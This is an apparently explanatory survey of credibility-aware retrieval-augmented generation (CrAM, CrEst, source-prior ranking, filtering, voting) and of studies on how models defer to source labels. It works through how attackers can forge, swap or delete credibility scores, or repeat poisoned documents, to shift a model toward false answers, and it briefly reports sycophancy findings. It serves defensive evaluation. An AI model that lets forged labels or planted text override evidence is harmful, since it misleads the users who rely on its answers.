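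This search relies on knowing which document is false. It finds heads through which a document strongly influences the answer, and CrAM then adjusts those heads using whatever scores it receives. If someone has forged the scores, choosing these heads probably makes the forgery more effective.

When a user asks a question, CrAM first rescales the documents' credibility scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This is called min-max normalisation:

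normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

In each selected head, the system multiplies each token's attention weight by its document's normalised score. The question and the instructions keep a score of 1. The system then divides all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose a selected head gives a total weight of 0.15 to each of five documents and 0.25 to the question. Four documents are honest and have credibility scores of 5. The fifth is poisoned, and an attacker has forged a score of 10 for it. Normalisation turns 5, 5, 5, 5, 10 into 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Multiplying each document's weight by its normalised score leaves the honest documents with no weight in this head and the poisoned document with 0.15. The question's weight stays at 0.25. Dividing by the sum, 0.40, gives final weights of 0.375 for the poisoned document and 0.625 for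 the question.

The next table gives the result for other scores, with the poisoned document always last.

| Credibility scores | Normalised scores | Weight of the honest documents | Weight of the poisoned document | Weight of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrAM not applied | none | 0.15 each | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.18 each | 0 | 0.29 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.18 each | 0 | 0.29 |
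| 9, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 each | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 8, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.08, 0, 0.08, 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 9, 9, 9, 0, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.89 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 0 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

CrAM treats scores of 9, 9, 9, 9, 8 exactly like 10, 10, 10, 10, 1, because its normalisation keeps only the order and relative spacing of the scores. A rater who gives the first set sees almost no difference between the documents, but CrAM gives the last one no weight. An attacker who raises the 8 to a 10 can therefore shift all the weight to that document.

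The effect of one forged score depends on the other scores. If the honest documents have different scores, as in the row with 8, 7, 8 and 9, most of them keep some weight, and together they still outweigh the poisoned document. If their scores are identical, they all lose their weight. The last row shows a less obvious attack, in which the forger lowers one honest document's score to 0 and leaves the poisoned document's score at 8. This makes 0 the bottom of the scale, so 8 is now close to the top and the poisoned document regains nearly all its influence.

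A forger may only be able to match the highest honest score. If all five documents then have a 10, the highest and lowest scores are the same and the formula divides by zero, so the software has to handle this case separately. If it leaves attention unchanged, the model behaves like one that doesn't use the scores.

These results follow from the published formula. Deng and colleagues did not measure them, because they tested correct scores and scores assigned by GPT-3.5, but no forged ones. The weights in the table describe only a selected head. Other heads still attend to the honest documents, so the model may answer correctly even where the table shows a weight of 0. But the model doesn't see a label that it could check against the content and reject, so any resistance has to come from the heads that CrAM doesn't change.

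### Scores based on agreement between documents

Some systems have no outside label to forge. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, calculate each document's credibility from its similarity to the other retrieved documents. They convert every document into a vector, a list of numbers that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. They then assume that there is an unseen "true" document close to most of the retrieved ones. The squared distances between three documents are enough to estimate how far one of them is from the true document:

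distance of document 1 from the truth = ½ × (d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃)

Here d₁₂ is the squared distance between documents 1 and 2, and so on. The credibility score is 1 divided by the result. For example, if the squared distance is 2 between two honest documents and 10 between each of them and a poisoned one, then the squared distance from the truth is ½ × (2 + 10 − 10) = 1 for each honest document and ½ × (10 + 10 − 2) = 9 for the poisoned one. The scores are therefore 1, 1 and about 0.11.

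An attacker can change these scores by adding documents, but not by editing a list of ratings. With two similar false documents and one honest one, the same calculation gives the honest document a score of 0.11. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour unreliable documents when these are the majority. Similar meaning is also an imperfect sign of agreement. A blog post that copies the honest accounts of the bridge and changes only the year might be very similar to them.

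One version of the system writes the calculated scores into the prompt, repeats the question with scores from several ways of making vectors, and selects the answer closest to the others. Another multiplies the model's attention by the averaged scores, much as CrAM does. Because both versions compute scores from the documents, an attacker would target the texts instead of the labels, but a wrong score would still affect the model in the same way.

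### Ranking by source

In the designs described so far, the model receives every document. A ranking system uses labels earlier, to choose which documents the model receives. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's system starts with an ordinary similarity search that retrieves three times as many documents as it needs, such as 15 to supply five. It then multiplies each document's similarity by a source value, which the researchers call a reliability prior, and passes the five documents with the highest results to the model. The source value depends only on the type of source given in the document's metadata (the information stored with a document in addition to its text). The values are 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organizations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated text, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated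 text. The researchers chose them by judgement and did not learn them from data.

Here is an invented set of documents on a medical question:

| Document | Similarity | Source type in the metadata | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 0.78 | peer-reviewed | 0.74 |
| Health ministry page | 0.80 | government | 0.72 |
| Newspaper report | 0.82 | established news | 0.62 |
| Poisoned post, correct label | 0.85 | AI-generated | 0.26 |
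| Poisoned post, forged label | 0.85 | peer-reviewed | 0.81 |

The forged label moves the post from last place to first. With a correct label, the post would have been unlikely to rank first. Similarity can't exceed 1, so an AI-generated document can score at most 0.30, and any peer-reviewed document in the pool with a similarity above 0.32 will beat it.

Removing a label also changes a source's score, because "unknown" has its own value. A peer-reviewed article that loses its label falls from 0.95 to 0.35, while an AI-generated post rises from 0.30 to 0.35. An attacker who can delete metadata but not write it can therefore demote good sources and slightly promote bad ones.

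The first search limits what labels can do. A document that isn't similar enough to the question to reach the pool of 15 never gets a score, whatever its label, so a forger still needs a text that matches the question. If an attacker fills the pool with closely matching false texts, even a peer-reviewed article just outside it gets no benefit from its high value.

Two optional features let a forged label affect other documents. One adds to each document's source value a small share of the values of its three nearest neighbours. If a forger changes the label of a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 from AI-generated to peer-reviewed, the document's value rises by about 0.06. The researchers found that this feature had only a marginal effect on their data. The other feature updates the value of a whole source type after each question. If the system flags a document as adversarial, the value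 for its type falls by 0.025. A false document with a "peer-reviewed" label could therefore lower the value of genuine peer-reviewed work. In the experiments, this feedback came from the correct answers, which a real system wouldn't have.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their system with ten false documents, all correctly labelled as AI-generated or user-generated. These tests didn't include forged metadata, which they consider a harder and more realistic threat. One of their charts does compare documents with "spoofed" labels to ordinary false documents, but the paper doesn't explain how they ran that comparison, so the chart offers little evidence about the size of the effect.

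A ranking system can also add the two ingredients. *ReliableRAG* breaks documents into short factual statements, has a language model rate each one, and ranks them by

score = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The label now belongs to a single statement, so one forged label promotes one claim and not a whole document. But its effect no longer depends on relevance. With α = 0.5 and both ingredients on a scale from 0 to 1, raising a statement's credibility from 0.1 to 0.9 always adds 0.4 to its score. When the system multiplies, relabelling an AI-generated document as peer-reviewed adds 0.55 if its similarity is 0.85 and only 0.13 if its similarity is 0.2. Adding therefore gives a forger more help with text that is only loosely related to the question.

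### Filtering and voting

Hard filtering, the crudest use of a label, discards every document below a threshold and gives the rest to the model without distinguishing among them. Deng et al. and Pan et al. both compare their own methods with filters of this kind. With a threshold of 5, raising a score from 4 to 6 admits a document, while raising it from 6 to 10 changes nothing. A forger only needs to know which side of the threshold a document falls on.

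When a filter discards documents by label, demotion can do more harm than inflation because it removes true documents from the prompt. If a forger raises only the label of the poisoned blog post about the bridge, the post passes the filter and the model receives all five documents, including the four true ones, just as a plain model would. If the forger swaps the labels instead, the model receives only the blog post, so it has no retrieved evidence for 1931 even if it ignores labels. In the presidential race example, demoting the real report would leave four passages marked "low", and a filter that discards "low" passages would leave the model with no documents.

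A system can soften this by making a poorly rated document less likely to be read without excluding it, as the weighted sampling of Shen and colleagues does. Hwang and colleagues combine selection with a vote. Their system goes through the sources from most to least reliable and stops when it has found a fixed number, κ, that have relevant information. The model answers the question separately from each of these sources' documents, and the answers enter the weighted vote described earlier, in which each source has a weight of N × reliability − 1, where N is the total number of sources.

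One forged rating has a limited effect because reliability can't exceed 1, so with N sources, no single source can have a weight above N − 1. Suppose there are six sources and an attacker raises a false one's reliability to 1.0, giving it a weight of 5. Honest sources with a reliability of 0.8 have a weight of 3.8 each. If the system consults three sources (κ = 3), the false one and two honest ones, the honest sources win by 7.6 to 5. If it consults only two (κ = 2), the false source faces one honest source and wins by 5 to 3.8. The researchers limited the number of sources consulted to save computing time, but a lower limit also reduces the number of ratings an attacker has to forge.

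## How strongly do plain models already react to labels?

Plain models may already follow signs of reliability. If they do, training a model to use labels adds less vulnerability than it seems to, because much of it was there before the training.

The accuracy formula from earlier shows how much this matters. Let q, the accuracy without labels, be 0.6 again, and suppose that a plain model follows the labels in its prompt half of the time (d = 0.5) and a trained model 80% of the time:

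| Model | d | Accuracy with every label inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no labels in the prompt | 0 | 0.60 |
| Plain, labels in the prompt | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Trained to use labels | 0.8 | 0.12 |

The trained model loses 0.48 in total, of which 0.30 comes from putting labels in the prompt and 0.18 from the training. The 0.5 in the middle row is invented. The experiments below give some idea of the real figure, though most of them test related cues, such as a source's name, its stated past accuracy, an instruction to trust documents, or a note on who wrote them.

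### The name of the source

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters. To keep them from relying on facts learned in training, the researchers used 373 fictional people, organizations, places and other entities. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions by changing one fact at a time, such as a person's nationality, and checked by hand that the alternatives were plausible.

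They invented the sources too. The newspapers have names modelled on real American ones but with fictional towns, the government agencies have names like "Civil Registry of" followed by such a town, the social media users have handles like @GrantedMortal7505, and the private individuals have common first and last names. Using invented newspapers tests how the model treats newspapers in general, without the influence of a real paper's political reputation.

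The model receives two tables that differ only in the disputed fact, then a question with two possible answers, A and B. The researchers read off the probability that the model gives to each answer, once without sources and once with a source named above each table. The source preference is the difference:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

P(A) is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. If a model gives A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source, and 0.80 when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, SP is 0.25, or 25 percentage points. The subtraction removes any preference for A that the model had for other reasons. The researchers also ran every pair with the tables in reverse order and averaged the results, since models tend to favour one position.

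All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one marked "No source available". When both claims had sources, the models overall favored government, then newspapers, then private persons and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model was also consistent, so one that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to persons also preferred government to persons.

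All the models also leaned towards newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers, and someone could easily falsify these figures. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

The test measures sensitivity to the source. Favouring the government agency isn't a mistake, because the entity doesn't exist and both tables are equally plausible, so the source is the only evidence. The result shows that a plain model treats a source's name as evidence without special training.

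Forcing a choice between A and B might exaggerate this, so the researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". When no sources were named, eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 10%, although they had no basis for choosing between A and B. Naming the sources lowered that probability from 59.4% to 45.8% for Qwen2.5-32B but raised it from 46.2% to 55.9% for Qwen2.5-14B. Eleven models still ranked the four types of source in the same order as before. The option to abstain therefore offers limited protection, at least in models of this size and generation answering without step-by-step reasoning.

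### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users, the most and least preferred types, and gave the social media side an advantage in numbers. They did this in three ways:

| How the social media claim appears | Different accounts | Copies of the table | Average shift in SP | Side the models preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points | social media |
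| Two accounts named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points | government |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points | social media |

Two accounts making the same claim reversed the preference when each had its own table, which repeated the text, but not when they shared one table, even though they formed the same majority in both cases. One account repeating itself had almost the same effect as two accounts agreeing. Models preferred the repeated claim even when it had no source.

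This limits the effect of a forged source name on a plain model. If the poisoned blog post in the bridge example carried the name of a government agency, its claim would still appear only once, while the competing claim would appear four times. But the same tendency helps an attacker who can add documents, because copies of a false claim can outweigh a good source without any forgery.

An instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition strengthened the original preferences, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order. The researchers therefore tried fine-tuning, on the smallest Gemma model, Gemma-3-4B. They kept one copy of the model unchanged, as a teacher, and trained a second copy, the student, to give the answers that the teacher gives when nothing is repeated. The training loss has two parts:

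loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they match. The first part preserves the student's ordinary preferences, and the second penalizes it for changing its answer when a table appears twice. The training data covered 12 entities, with newspapers and private persons as the sources. The researchers tested the student on the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users as the sources, and combined the fine-tuning with a prompt that asks the model to consider the sources' credibility.

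When a government claim faced an unattributed one, repetition shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 points. Training reduced this shift to 9.55 points, a 79.2% drop. It also reduced the model's preference for the government claim without repetition from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so the model kept 72.5% of that preference. When the government claim faced one from a social media user, training reduced the shift from 33.2 to 7.2 points and raised the preference for the government claim from 3.4 to 9.1 points. These results come from one small model, averaged over seven training runs, and the researchers don't know whether the method works on realistic documents.

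Schuster and colleagues present this training as a defence against repeated disinformation, and it works against that attack. But it may make the model more vulnerable to forged sources than the plain model was, which they did not test. The trained model keeps its preference for a government agency even when other text contradicts the agency more than once, and two different sources with a table each now sway it about as little as two sources sharing a table. Several honest documents would then do less to counter a false claim under a forged government name.

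### A statement of past accuracy

Questions about fictional entities have no correct answers, so a model's responses to them can't be judged right or wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) used real questions with known answers. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken, and the paper examines whether models do this to please the user or because they treat any claim in the prompt as evidence. It tested GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, which were all current models in October 2026.

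The researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, and kept those that the model answered correctly on its own. To each question they added one sentence endorsing a wrong option, which another model had picked as the most plausible wrong answer. In one experiment, the sentence was attributed to "an independent source" described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and only this percentage changed between versions of a question. A model that chose the endorsed option had given up a correct answer because of one unsupported sentence.

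The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. They could not check the percentage from the sentence, which makes it much like a numerical credibility score.

Some of this is sound reasoning. Suppose that a question has ten options and that a source's mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong ones. If the source is right with probability p, its endorsement should multiply the odds of the endorsed option, compared with any other, by

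p ÷ ((1 − p) / 9) = 9p / (1 − p)

This gives 2.25 for a source that is right 20% of the time, 9 for one that is right 50% of the time and 81 for one that is right 90% of the time. A model that assigns its own answer 20 times the probability of the endorsed one should keep its answer in the first two cases and switch in the third. Shapira and colleagues judge a switch by the support available when the model makes it, not by whether the new answer is right, so this switch would count as justified even if somebody had invented the 90% figure.

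Other versions of the added sentence attributed the wrong answer to the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. The models followed credible outside sources far more often than they followed the user. When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt, the models that changed their answer chose the professor's more often. Telling the model that an independent grader, not the user, would see its reply made little difference, so approval-seeking doesn't explain the behaviour well.

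The models differed greatly, so there is no single plain-model baseline. In a further test, the model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and for these the added sentence endorsed the correct answer. Across both halves, Sonnet 5 adopted the suggested answer 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% of the time when it came from a source described as trustworthy. The figures for Opus 5 were 21% and 27%. If both models treated credibility labels as they treated these sources, training could hardly make Sonnet 5 more deferential but could make Opus 5 much more so.

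Opus 5 was resistant, but it also rejected good corrections. The same tradeoff appeared within single models. Instructions against sycophancy mentioned only the user, yet they made the frontier models less willing to accept answers from trustworthy sources as well as from the user. The two declines were closely correlated (0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match).

The researchers looked for the cause inside two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal they expected to most reduce agreement with a mistaken user, and set them to zero. On new questions with the same kinds of prompt, Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Its general abilities stayed about the same, but reliable sources also lost much of their influence, whether they were right or wrong. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights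 again using only claims from reliable sources, roughly a third were the same. Two selections based on different samples of sycophancy examples shared 70% to 85% of their weights, and a selection based on recalling facts shared about 1%. Deference to sources thus seems to be part of how a plain model uses its prompt, and a developer who removes it will probably lose some useful corrections too.

Knowing an answer protects a model from misleading context less than its confidence suggests. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 attempts. After they added misleading context, its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 33.8%. In a test where other agents argued for or hinted at a wrong answer, models were better at keeping their correct answers when they also knew related facts.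 Qwen2.5-32B lost 16.0% of its accuracy on the facts whose related facts it knew best and 25.7% on those whose related facts it knew least. Retrieval systems exist largely for questions outside a model's knowledge, where this protection is weakest.

### An instruction to trust the documents

Many credibility-aware systems combine labels with an instruction to rely on them. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an instruction alone, testing 15 systems on three collections of questions. The systems were seven commercial or other large models accessed over the internet, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6; four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters; and four search agents that their developers had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to answer from search results.

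Each question came with a passage that supported the correct answer. The researchers edited one statement in the passage so that it supported a particular wrong answer, and gave the model one of two instructions. The strict instruction made the documents the primary source of truth and added, "Answer concisely even if the documents appear mistaken." The soft one allowed the model to use the documents but told it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". The documents had no credibility labels.

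The misleading rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the planted answer, among those it answered correctly without documents. This excludes errors the model would have made anyway. The strict instruction raised the rate for all 15 systems on every collection. The average increase was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the collection. The table shows results for four of the systems on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, averaged over three positions of the planted answer within the passage.

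| System | Misleading rate, strict | Misleading rate, soft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% | 12.0 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3% | 26.0% | 12.3 points |
| Search-R1 (a search agent) | 49.6% | 41.3% | 8.3 points |

The two strongest models in the table followed the documents more than twice as often when two added sentences told them to do so even if the documents looked wrong. Comparing a credibility-aware system with a plain one therefore requires keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If only the credibility-aware prompt tells the model to rely on the documents, some of the difference will come from that instruction rather than the labels.

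The search agents had the highest misleading rates under the soft instruction. That fits the suspicion that training a model to use retrieved text makes it easier to mislead with such text, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The systems also differ in other ways, and each system's rate covers a different set of questions.

Greater deference should also help when the documents are right and the model is wrong. Zhou and colleagues looked for this benefit in a separate audit of 500 TriviaQA questions, using compressed versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. For questions the model had answered correctly without documents, they counted how often an edited passage replaced the correct answer with the planted one. For questions it had answered incorrectly, they counted how often an unedited passage led to the correct answer.

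| Model and measure | Soft | Strict | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, correct answer replaced | 50.5% | 64.5% | +14.0 (11.1 to 17.0) |
| Qwen3-8B, correct answer replaced | 54.2% | 63.8% | +9.7 (6.8 to 12.6) |
| Llama-3-8B, wrong answer corrected | 72.4% | 70.4% | −2.1 (−5.1 to 1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B, wrong answer corrected | 72.9% | 73.0% | +0.1 (−1.5 to 1.8) |

The strict instruction clearly did more harm than the soft one with edited passages, and the audit found no clear gain in corrections. The intervals for corrections include zero, so a small gain or loss remains possible. One likely reason for the missing gain is that the models already accepted most corrections under the soft instruction. A model that can't answer a question without the document is unlikely to reject it, so the extra pressure mainly affects questions the model can already answer. If credibility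 labels work the same way, making a model defer to them more could do more harm under attack than good in normal use. However, both models in the audit are small, and no person checked the edited passages.

### False labels for authorship

Only one of these experiments, on authorship, attached deliberately false labels to retrieved documents. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Abolghasemi (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Each model received a question and a set of retrieved documents, one of which contained the answer, and had to answer with citations. Each set included both human-written documents and documents that a language model had rewritten without changing their content.

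Abolghasemi presented the same documents in three ways: without labels, with the true label "Human" or "LLM" on each, and with the two labels swapped. The third version is like the label swap described earlier, but with authorship labels instead of credibility labels. The results below are for Llama-3-8B on 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. For each question, a person had written the document with the answer and an LLM had written the others. Precision is the share of the model's citations that point to the right document, and recall is how often the model cites that document.

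| Labels | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 71.0% | 76.6% |
| True ("Human" on the right document) | 59.9% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Exchanged ("LLM" on the right document) | 44.8% | 69.2% | 76.2% |

When a human had written the right document, true labels improved the citations and false ones made them worse than no labels. When an LLM had written it, false labels helped because they marked it "Human". Precision was then 57.2% with false labels and 45.4% with true ones. So the model reacted to the word on the label and not to any quality of the text. Across the three models and both arrangements, labeling the right document "Human" instead of "LLM" raised precision on this collection by 5.8 to 15.1 points, and GPT-4 reacted least.

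The answers themselves hardly changed: the share of correct answers never differed by more than 2.8 points between true and exchanged labels. For Llama in the table, the share was 0.4 points lower with false labels than with no labels, which is the closest thing in these experiments to the extra harm defined earlier. But the other documents in each set were irrelevant and not written to support a wrong answer, so the false labels didn't make any wrong answer look more reliable. The same shift of attention might have done more damage if the set had included a poisoned document.

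### Why credibility labels may act differently

None of these figures measures how strongly a plain model responds to a credibility label. A name such as "Civil Registry" carries associations from the model's training text, and a stated accuracy of 90% has a definite meaning even if it's false, but the word "high" in front of a passage has neither unless the prompt explains it. This may be why Pan and colleagues found that existing models made little use of credibility labels in a prompt, although models of similar size react readily to the name of a source.

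A model's statements about credibility are also a poor guide to how it answers. Schuster and colleagues asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the preferences the models had shown when choosing between tables. Of 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types or features, 139 showed a significantly stronger preference in the same direction when asked directly, but 38 showed a significant preference in the opposite direction. A developer who uses a language model to rate sources may therefore get labels that conflict with the preferences the same model shows when it answers from those sources.

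Credentials can also influence a model without coming through an official channel. When Shapira and colleagues had a lookup tool return the wrong answer, it was one of the most influential sources they tried. Most models followed that answer nearly as often when the user merely said the tool had returned it. In a retrieval system, an attacker who can't access the labels could similarly try claiming an impressive origin in the document itself, and a plain model would be exposed to this too.

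The two studies that include frontier models from 2026 tested statements about sources and instructions about documents. Neither put credibility labels on retrieved documents, and the tests of source names and authorship labels used smaller or older models. Results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 differed too much to safely guess how a current model would respond to a forged "high" label.

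## How much do correct labels help, and how much is lost when they are wrong by accident?

Adding one false document to the retrieved passages can make a model less accurate than it is without retrieval. Deng and colleagues measured this on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For every question, they took four closely matching Wikipedia passages and had GPT-3.5 write a short news item supporting a wrong answer. The table shows how often Llama3-8B gave exactly the reference answer (exact match). "Correct scores" means 10 for each true passage and 1 for the false item.

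| What the model receives | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 55.7% | 20.6% |
| Four true passages | 64.3% | 33.1% |
| Four true passages and one false item, no scores | 36.8% | 16.0% |
| The same five, with correct scores in the prompt | 53.5% | 29.9% |
| The same five, with correct scores used by CrAM | 64.4% | 36.9% |

With the false item present, the model did worse than with no documents. Writing correct scores into the prompt recovered more than half of the loss. CrAM, which uses the scores to change the model's attention, recovered all of it.

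On both sets of questions, CrAM even scored higher than the model did with only the four true passages, because the false items often included the correct answer in a denial, such as the claim that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. When the researchers blanked out the correct answers in these items, CrAM scored 63.7% on TriviaQA and 33.8% on Natural Questions, within a point of the results for true passages alone.

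Correct scores in the prompt didn't help every model. On TriviaQA, they raised Qwen1.5-7B only from 25.0% to 27.4% and lowered Llama2-13B from 28.0% to 23.1%, while CrAM brought the same two models to 52.9% and 59.9%. So even a perfect label helps little if the model can't use it. But Llama3-8B gained almost 17 points from scores in the prompt, which is direct evidence that some models respond to credibility labels without special training.

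Attackers can also write far more effective text than these news items. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) planted one document in a collection without knowing how the system worked or what people would ask. On questions about time-sensitive events, GPT-4o mini gave the planted answer about three-quarters of the time.

### Training without labels can explain much of the gain

Pan and colleagues tested their trained models, called CAG, on 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes. Each question came with a real report and invented articles, which made up 50%, 67% or 75% of the total. Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

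The researchers also trained a control model, "vanilla IFT" (instruction fine-tuning). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, the model underlying CAG-7B, on matching data but left out the labels and kept the original short answers. The figures below come from the paper's breakdown by share of invented articles. The paper's main results table covers only the case where 75% of the articles are invented, and it disagrees with the breakdown in places. For Llama-2-70B without labels, for instance, the table gives 43.0% and the breakdown gives 19.2%.

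| Model | Labels in the prompt | 50% invented | 75% invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | no | 34.0% | 23.1% |
| ChatGPT | yes | 60.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | no | 22.5% | 18.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | yes | 25.4% | 21.3% |
| Vanilla IFT | no | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| Vanilla IFT | yes | 48.1% | about 42% |
| CAG-7B | yes | 47.3% | 44.2% |

With half of the articles in this test invented, labels raised the accuracy of ChatGPT, here a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, by 26 points and put it well ahead of CAG-7B. That result doesn't fit Pan and colleagues' description of ChatGPT as having limited sensitivity to credibility. However, the prompt with labels also told the model to take credibility into account, so part of the gain may come from that instruction. The description fits better on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several passages, where ChatGPT scored 19.4% without labels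 and 18.2% with them. The labels there reflected only how well a passage matched the question, not whether it was true.

Comparison with the control model casts doubt on how much CAG's training adds. At the 50% level, CAG-7B scored 24.8 points higher than the untrained Llama-2-7B without labels. The control scored 23.8 points higher than the same baseline, with no labels in its training or test. The one-point difference is about five questions out of 480, too few to be meaningful. At 75%, CAG-7B led the control by 7.3 points, but adding labels to the control's prompt closed most of that gap.

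On other tests, CAG-7B did much better than the control. On 2WikiMHQA, another set of questions that need several passages, it scored 57.8%, compared with 24.5% for the control without labels and 33.4% with labels. But CAG's training data included both written explanations and labels, while the control's had neither. When ChatGPT was prompted to analyse each document's content and credibility before answering, its score on questions about recent news rose from 67.3% to 80.6%, close to CAG-7B's 82.6%. Some of the apparent benefit of labels may therefore come from reasoning before answering.

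The scoring may favour CAG too. Pan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the right words anywhere, and a longer answer has more chances to include them. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, CAG-7B's answers were about four times as long as the control's. Deng and colleagues found that CAG-13B's long answers scored very badly on exact match, so they compared it with CrAM on more lenient measures. CrAM still scored higher in most cases.

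Pan and colleagues didn't test CAG-7B without labels or with deliberately wrong ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse it would do without correct labels. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are outdated, and only the differences between conditions may still be informative.

### What an imperfect rater costs

In the tests above, the researchers planted the false articles themselves, so they could label them correctly. A system in real use has to estimate its labels, and some of the estimates are wrong.

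Pan and colleagues compared two sets of labels for the same texts. One came from the search program's relevance scores. The other was ideal, with "high" for passages that contained the supporting evidence and "low" for the rest.

| Test | CAG-7B, search labels | CAG-7B, ideal labels |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 34.0% | 62.6% |
| 2WikiMHQA | 56.2% | 69.8% |
| ASQA | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| Average | 46.6% | 61.0% |

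The average gain was 14.4 points, and almost all of it came from the two sets of questions that need several passages. In MuSiQue, each question comes with 20 passages, of which about 18 are distractors, so ideal labels point the model to the two passages that together contain the answer. No real rater could do this without already knowing the answer, so 62.6% is an upper bound. Still, changing only the labels raised accuracy on MuSiQue by almost 29 points, which shows how strongly labels can affect a trained model.

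Making the labels more detailed didn't make up for their imprecision. Accuracy fell in 12 of 16 combinations of untrained model and test when scores from 0 to 9 replaced the three levels.

Deng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score each document from its own knowledge. They measured the scores' quality by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. A perfect rater has an AUC of 1, and random scoring has an AUC of 0.5. GPT-3.5's AUC was 0.801, so it ranked the false document above the true one in about one pair out of five. The next table shows how these scores affected Llama3-8B.

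| Use of the scores | TriviaQA, correct scores | TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 scores | Natural Questions, correct scores | Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrAM | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36.9% | 30.7% |
| Discarding low-scored documents | 64.3% | 57.7% | 33.1% | 26.6% |
| Scores in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% | 29.9% | 24.2% |

The researchers didn't test discarding passages based on correct scores, but doing so would leave exactly the four true passages, so the table uses the results for those.

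With no scores, the model got 36.8% on TriviaQA and 16.0% on Natural Questions, so even flawed scores were much better than none. CrAM lost about 8% of its benefit on TriviaQA and about 30% on Natural Questions. The loss may have been larger on Natural Questions because the rater, GPT-3.5, had more trouble recognizing false items there. Llama3-8B answered far fewer of those questions correctly without documents, and GPT-3.5 could probably answer fewer of them too.

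### Discarding documents or keeping them

Discarding low-scored documents did better in this test than its reputation suggests. For one model, it trailed CrAM by 4.5 points on TriviaQA and 4.1 on Natural Questions, and for the other two the gap was between 1.4 and 2.6 points. Discarding also doesn't depend on the model's ability to interpret a score. With Llama2-13B on TriviaQA, it reached 54.4%, compared with 20.5% when the same GPT-3.5 scores were put in the prompt.

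Pan and colleagues' results are more mixed. On their questions about recent news, where many retrieved articles were outdated or irrelevant, discarding worked better than showing labels to untrained models. Mistral-7B scored 59.8% without labels, 67.9% with labels and 80.0% after discarding. But on the polluted news at the 75% level, ChatGPT scored 40.8% with labels and 29.1% after discarding.

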